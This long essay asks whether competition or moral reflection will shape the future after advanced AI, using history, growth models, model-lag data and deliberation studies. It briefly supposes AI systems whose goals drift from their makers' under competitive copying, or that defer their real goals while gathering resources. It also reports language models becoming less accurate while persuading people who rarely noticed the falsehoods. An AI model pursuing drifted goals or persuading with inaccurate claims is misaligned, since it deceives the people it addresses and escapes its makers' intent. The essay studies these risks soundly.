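In his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how rivalry can override rulers' preferences. Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes societies more than societies choose their technology. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition limits which choices can last, in response to critics who object that people reject and redesign machines all the time. If one state builds railways and its neighbour refuses, the neighbour may have to build its own, find a protector or accept defeat. After enough such contests, the surviving states have railways, whether or not their rulers wanted them.

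Dafoe argues that both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. A study of one ministry over ten years will show officials making real choices, while a comparison of continents over centuries will mostly show which choices survived. Competition also weeds out choices only when a technology gives a real advantage, rivals are close enough to use it, and there is time for those who refuse it to lose.

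These conditions often fail. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would help them compete. Assadi also suggests that such choices survive more easily when technology changes fast, because the next technology arrives before the best way of using the last one has spread. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, argues that more paths were viable than we tend to assume. These cases are weaker evidence against Dafoe if the societies were isolated and had few rivals.

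### Japan and China under foreign pressure

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and British and French troops entered Beijing in 1860. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry brought four warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. Neither China nor Japan had a navy that could resist.

Japan's new leaders, who overthrew the shogun in 1868, copied foreign institutions as well as foreign weapons. The first railway opened in 1872, conscription followed in 1873, and the constitution of 1889 borrowed heavily from Prussia's. China's Qing dynasty built arsenals and shipyards from the 1860s and bought modern warships from Germany, but it changed its administration much less. In 1877 Qing officials bought and tore up a short railway that a British firm had built near Shanghai.

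Japan defeated China in 1894–95 and took Taiwan and an indemnity worth more than twice the Qing government's yearly revenue. China's share of world manufacturing also fell, from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62 per cent, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank. Much of that change reflects Europe's growth, so it does not measure how much Qing policy harmed China's economy.

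The comparison can't isolate the effect of copying rather than refusing, because Japan's leaders had China's defeat as a warning and the Qing also had to fight the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, which killed tens of millions of people. Copying did not save the old rulers in either country. The shogunate fell within fifteen years of Perry's arrival. After another defeat in 1900, the Qing accepted far-reaching reforms, including a western-style army, and in 1911 soldiers of that army began the revolution that ended the dynasty. Foreign pressure removed regimes and institutions, but both states survived, although China lost territory.

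The pressure to copy also varies over time. A study summarised by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more evenly among states, and that changes in the balance of power come before changes in adoption. If AI follows this pattern, other countries would copy most slowly when one power is far ahead.

### Warfare and the growth of states

Peter Turchin and colleagues tested whether competition produced large, complex societies in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used Seshat, a database of the features of past societies, and compared 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined rising farm productivity with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. On this account, people within reach of mounted armies had to organise on a larger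 scale or submit to a society that had.

According to Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time*, the study measured the intensity of conflict between societies indirectly, by the variety and sophistication of their weapons. But weapons can also spread through trade, and complex societies may be better at making them. In a public debate that Turchin describes in *Is war creative*, the opposing side made a similar argument, that warfare was a side effect of growing complexity.

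*Rise of the war machines*, a 2021 study, partly answers this objection. It found that military technology followed world population, connections between regions, ironworking and horse riding, while a state's own population, territory and quality of government played no major role. But it also used Seshat, as did six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity in a 2026 review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*. An error in the database could therefore affect most of this research.

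Competition also does not push every society in the same direction. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often shrunk and become simpler, although increases in complexity were more common. None of these studies measured what rulers wanted, so they cannot show whether competition changed rulers' values or only the size of the societies they ruled.

### Staying in power with different values

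Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers usually outnumbered foragers when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died out or became farmers themselves, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. A band that took up farming lost the way of life it had been defending, though it might keep its land and its leaders.

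The same could happen to AI systems, or to digital copies of people. If owners can copy and modify them easily, the versions that work hardest will spread, and after many rounds their goals may differ from those their makers gave them. Assadi also draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 1998 that space settlers who spend resources on anything except further expansion would lose out to those who spend everything on it. Hanson also argues that today's wealth may be temporary. If growth eventually stops and population catches up, most people will again live near subsistence and have little to spare for ideals.

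Assadi lists three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a large advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, its probability is at least the chance that none of them appears. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of failing to appear, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put that probability at 12.5 per cent or more. To get that minimum below 1 per cent, the three chances of failure would have to be about 21 per cent each.

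One reply is that AI systems with almost any goal could compete equally well. A system whose final goal is to fill the galaxy with music has the same reason to gather resources now as one whose only goal is to spread, and it can turn to music once it is safe. Assadi credits early versions of this argument to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. If the argument is right, competition would reward skill and patience without favouring any final goal.

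The reply is more convincing for AI than for people. Farmers' children grew up on farms and learned farmers' values, whereas an AI system with fixed goals could change its methods without changing its goals. But this works only if the AI is willing to put off acting on those goals and a safe time to act on them eventually comes. Suppose a group's rivals grow at 3 per cent a year, while honouring its values reduces its own growth to 2.9 per cent. If they start at the same size, the group will be about 91 per cent of its rivals' size after a century and 38 per cent after a thousand years, so even a small difference in growth becomes decisive if the competition never ends.

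### When a lead grows

Whether a lead shrinks or grows depends partly on whether bigger economies grow faster. If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year, their relative sizes stay the same. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that after AGI a bigger economy could grow faster, because output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output.

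A simple version of this is d*y*/d*t* = 0.1*y*², where *y* is output. The growth rate is 0.1*y*, so a leader with an output of 2 starts out growing at 20 per cent per period and a follower with an output of 1 at 10 per cent. If output starts at *y*₀, it is *y*₀ / (1 − 0.1*y*₀*t*) after *t* periods.

| Periods | Leader | Follower | Leader's output divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
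| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

The leader's output would become infinite after five periods, so the equation can only apply until growth reaches some physical limit. The follower grows along the same curve and stays exactly five periods behind, yet the leader becomes many times larger than the follower.

Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Even if it does, a single country may not benefit, because countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded freely with each other, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. A leader, alone or with allies, therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose about eightfold during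 the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers around the world. Davidson replies that a dominant economy could reduce its trade gradually, or accept a short-term loss in return for lasting dominance. Allies might also refuse to set a precedent that could be used against them. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding agreements might prevent such a split.

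### How far behind are the followers?

So far, rivals have caught up with each advance in AI within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best proprietary models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

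Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

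These figures do not measure how long any one company leads, because the record among closed models passes from one company to another. They also leave out unreleased models, so the true gap may be longer. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

If progress speeds up, a lag of a few months will leave followers much further behind in what their systems can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can handle, measured by how long each task would take a person. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If task length doubled every month and open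 models stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be about 21.

Having an equally good model also does not give a competitor the leader's computing power. Frey (2025) reported in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that Nvidia supplied about 92 per cent of the specialised chips used to train large language models. A small firm or a poor country might download an excellent model but be able to run only a fraction of the copies that a leading company could.

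### Can a leader stop others from copying?

Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. A rival can train its own AI on the answers of a model it pays to use, or buy a robot and take it apart. Much of the world's labour, machinery and raw materials is outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn more by using their systems in foreign factories than by keeping them at home, and the new robots would then be abroad from the start.

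A government could forbid such sales, but it would have to overrule its own companies and make the country poorer for a time. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort of this kind. The most likely version is an extension of the limits that the United States and its allies already put on exports of AI chips. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argued that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know them. That would help against spies, but customers could still take a product apart to learn how it works.

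A single company might coordinate better than a country, but it would start with far less capital. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of robots and factories and a monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the monopoly lasted nine more months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Davidson first thought growth that fast was unlikely, then added that it seemed more plausible if it followed a burst of AI-driven software research. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene.

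Tight control may slow the leader down as well. Frey argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different ideas, and that central planning works best when the path is already known. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite but fell behind in computing, where competing firms in Silicon Valley outdid its planned research centre at Zelenograd. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones. But about two thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes, and Japan lost ground when innovation moved to software. Frey sees a similar danger in China today, where the government steers credit and contracts towards politically reliable firms.

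These cases support the view that control holds a country back, though each country also had other problems. They may be a poor guide to a leader with advanced AI, because such a leader could run thousands of competing research projects under one owner. And a leader that stagnates loses its position only if somebody else is still innovating. As Caplan has argued, a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

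### When holding is easier than taking

A leader can also keep its position without outgrowing anyone, if attack becomes much harder than defence. Suppose three powers control 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the world's territory and none can profitably invade another. Those shares could last indefinitely. Strong defences would also protect each power's values, because a state that cannot be conquered is free to keep customs that make it poorer.

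Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, but as MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay, new weapons eventually overcame them. Distance protected the Andaman Islanders, who could go on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Nuclear weapons now give even a poor country like North Korea some protection from much richer enemies. Economic shares can still change, since a country that is safe from invasion can grow more slowly than its neighbours.

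Space could make economic shares last too. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson points out that a country could use a temporary technological lead to claim most of the rest. Other countries might later match its technology but would have far less energy. MacAskill extends the argument to other stars. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them, and an auction of them would favour whoever was richest at the time. It is unknown whether defence would be easier at such distances. If it is, the first controllers of advanced AI could keep their advantage even if rivals later matched their technology, as long as their lead was large when settlement began.

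## Does reflection change what powerful people want?

The first people to control advanced AI might change their values even if they kept their lead. Some people hope that rulers who began with different values would come to agree if they had enough time, information and good arguments. If they did, it would matter much less who started in control.

Reflection would make the future depend less on who rules only if it made possible rulers want more similar things. If it made every possible ruler care more about foreigners by the same amount, the gaps between them would remain, and the future would depend on who rules as much as before.

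William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set a higher standard in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view and want to act on it. Even a global dictatorship could then turn out well, and a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected this.

A ruler who chooses to reflect can also choose the advisers, and can stop when the conclusions become unwelcome. But debate that voters, rivals or protesters force on a ruler can change policy without changing the ruler's mind.

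### Why Britain turned against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against slavery is a good test because a powerful state seems to have acted on moral grounds at great cost. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in most British colonies. The navy hunted slave ships until the 1860s.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), arguing that the slave economy was still growing and that mass campaigning ended the trade. The figures favour Drescher, since Britain's shares of the slave trade and of world sugar production were both rising. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar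 in 1805–06.

Britain clearly made a sacrifice in the campaign, but its size is uncertain. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that the campaign cost Britain 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died, mainly of disease. Patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 of the 1.78 per cent. Most of the rest cannot be observed directly, because it is income that Britain might have earned by continuing to trade in slaves and supply them to its sugar colonies. The items in the estimate also add up to 1.95 per cent, and match the published total only if the 0.17 per cent for lost exports to West Africa is left out.

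It is less clear that reflection caused the change. By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons already considered slavery immoral, but no significant group pressed for action until the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argues that the American Revolution helped close the gap. Britons and colonists had accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to restore the nation's moral standing.

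Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on religion and party politics. Many abolitionists were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who feared that God would punish the whole country for slavery. Only about thirty MPs were firmly committed to their cause. But petitions in 1791–92 carried about 390,000 signatures, and by 1807 conservatives found abolition easier to concede than parliamentary reform. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up an estimated 21 per cent of voters, enough to demand emancipation. A large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 added to the pressure.

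Principle still mattered once the policy was in place. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan found from parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. But there were limits to the costs Parliament would accept. Tariffs protecting sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year, and in 1846 Parliament voted to phase them out.

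### Could abolition have failed?

MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. He relied partly on Brown's work. The Dutch case supports his argument, because the Netherlands was rich and commercial but had little popular opposition to slavery, and it kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

The movement's timing and leadership look contingent, but the stronger claim, that slavery might never have ended, is harder to support. Several northern American states had begun to abolish slavery by 1784, and in 1792 Denmark decided to end its slave trade. These events were not fully independent, because campaigners in different countries influenced each other, but they show that abolition did not depend on a single vote in London.

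Today's almost universal condemnation of slavery is weak evidence that separate societies reasoned their way to the same conclusion. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts, including naval force against Brazil, with ending about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade. People can come to believe what others first forced them to accept. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

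### What happens when people deliberate?

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas for America in One Room, an experiment on how people's views change when they hear balanced arguments. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions but did not attend.

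In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report that Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals they discussed, and moved closer on 22 of those 26. Support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent among Republicans, and support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats. But the average gap between the parties across the 26 proposals shrank only from about 3.9 to 3.0 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so about three quarters of the disagreement remained.

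Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that even these shifts in policy views had largely reversed after ten months, leaving no clear difference from the control group. But a year after the deliberation, participants' voting intentions favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. However, people willing to spend a weekend discussing policy may have differed from the control group in other ways, and a swing towards one candidate is not the same as convergence.

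AI could make such discussions cheaper. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. The mediator read a small group's opinions and drafted a statement its members could accept. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But people can accept the same statement for different reasons, and nobody in either experiment had to give up any power.

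### Persuasion without better reasons

People can also change their minds without hearing better arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for assigned positions, from both left and right, on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence, but this made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others. Making more claims made models more persuasive, but falsehoods did not seem to help in themselves, since a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive.

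Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a second study, the debaters returned after coaching and were as persuasive as an AI that had to write at human length and speed. People were poor at noticing false claims, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

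The effect of a single conversation with AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. A ruler who consulted an AI adviser every day might be affected for longer, but the experiments did not test this.

If rulers with different values all used similar AI advisers, they might come to agree because of how a developer had trained the advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Such agreement would increase the influence of whoever first controlled AI. One safeguard would be to give each ruler equally capable advisers who argued for opposing views.

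### Have the world's values moved closer together?

Wealth, education and contact between cultures have not made countries agree. The World Values Survey has repeated many of the same questions around the world since 1981. Among the 76 countries surveyed more than once, answers had moved further apart by 2022 on 27 of 40 questions about values. The gaps between countries grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

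Some countries moved in the same direction but at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a study of 25,422 people in 90 societies, is also compatible with growing differences between countries.

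The divergence has slowed since the 2000s, and neighbouring countries have become more alike. The divergence is evidence against the idea that modern life brings agreement by itself, but it is weaker evidence about reflection, because few people anywhere form their values through long, careful study of opposing arguments.

### Why reflection might not bring agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even very good reflection would lead to full agreement. People with different moral views now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure malaria. But with the resources of a galaxy, the first might create minds that feel constant bliss and have hardly any desires, which the second might consider almost worthless.

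They mainly argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not moral questions have objectively correct answers. If such answers exist, they may seem so strange that people refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If none exist, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions, even with perfect information and logic.

Wealth may not make people more altruistic either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate is around 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn.

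These are good reasons to doubt complete agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, so even agreement on most questions might not lead to one. But partial agreement could still make the future depend less on who first takes control. If reflection led every likely ruler to reject slavery and torture, the choice of ruler would matter much less to most people, even if the rulers disagreed about what to do with distant galaxies.

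### Trade instead of agreement

Groups that never fully agree might still trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider partial agreement combined with trade or compromise the most likely route to a future close to the best possible, though only under the right conditions. Suppose there are 10 nearby star systems and 90 distant ones. Group A wants only the nearby systems, while group B values all 100 equally. Each group starts with half of each kind. If A gives B its 45 distant systems in return for B's 5 nearby ones, both do much better:

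| Situation | How much of what it wants A gets | How much of what it wants B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, before trade | 50% | 50% |
| Equal shares, after trade | 100% | 90% |
| Equal shares, but both value all systems equally | 50% | 50% |
| A starts with everything | 100% | 0% |

The third row shows that trade achieves little when both groups want as much as possible of the same thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to be a serious problem, because very rich groups may run out of wants that are easy to satisfy. Bargaining also allows groups to make threats. If one group cares about animals and another does not, the second could threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources.

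In the last row, B has nothing to offer and must depend on A's generosity, so trade cannot make up for an extreme concentration of power. Trade works best if many groups still have something to bargain with when they make the most important decisions, although those who start with more will still usually get more.

### Who rules during a long reflection?

Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then take time to decide what kind of future it wants, before doing anything irreversible. He and MacAskill call this period the long reflection, and it could last centuries.

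Somebody would have to stop impatient groups from settling other star systems or locking in their own values during the reflection. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would require something like a world government. A government that could stop everyone else from acting early might also be able to stay in power after the reflection was supposed to end.

Political institutions could also restrict debate. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. During Britain's war with revolutionary France, the government banned meetings of more than fifty people and opened private letters. It suppressed most reform groups, but not the religious groups behind the anti-slavery campaign.

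The longer the reflection lasted, the more chances somebody would have to take it over. If the risk of a takeover were 1 per cent a year, it would reach about 63 per cent over a century and 87 per cent over two. Dividing power among several bodies might reduce the yearly risk. AI systems that can preserve their controllers' values might also be able to enforce an end date that the controllers could not change. But somebody would have to choose that date, and decide who could take part, before the reflection began.
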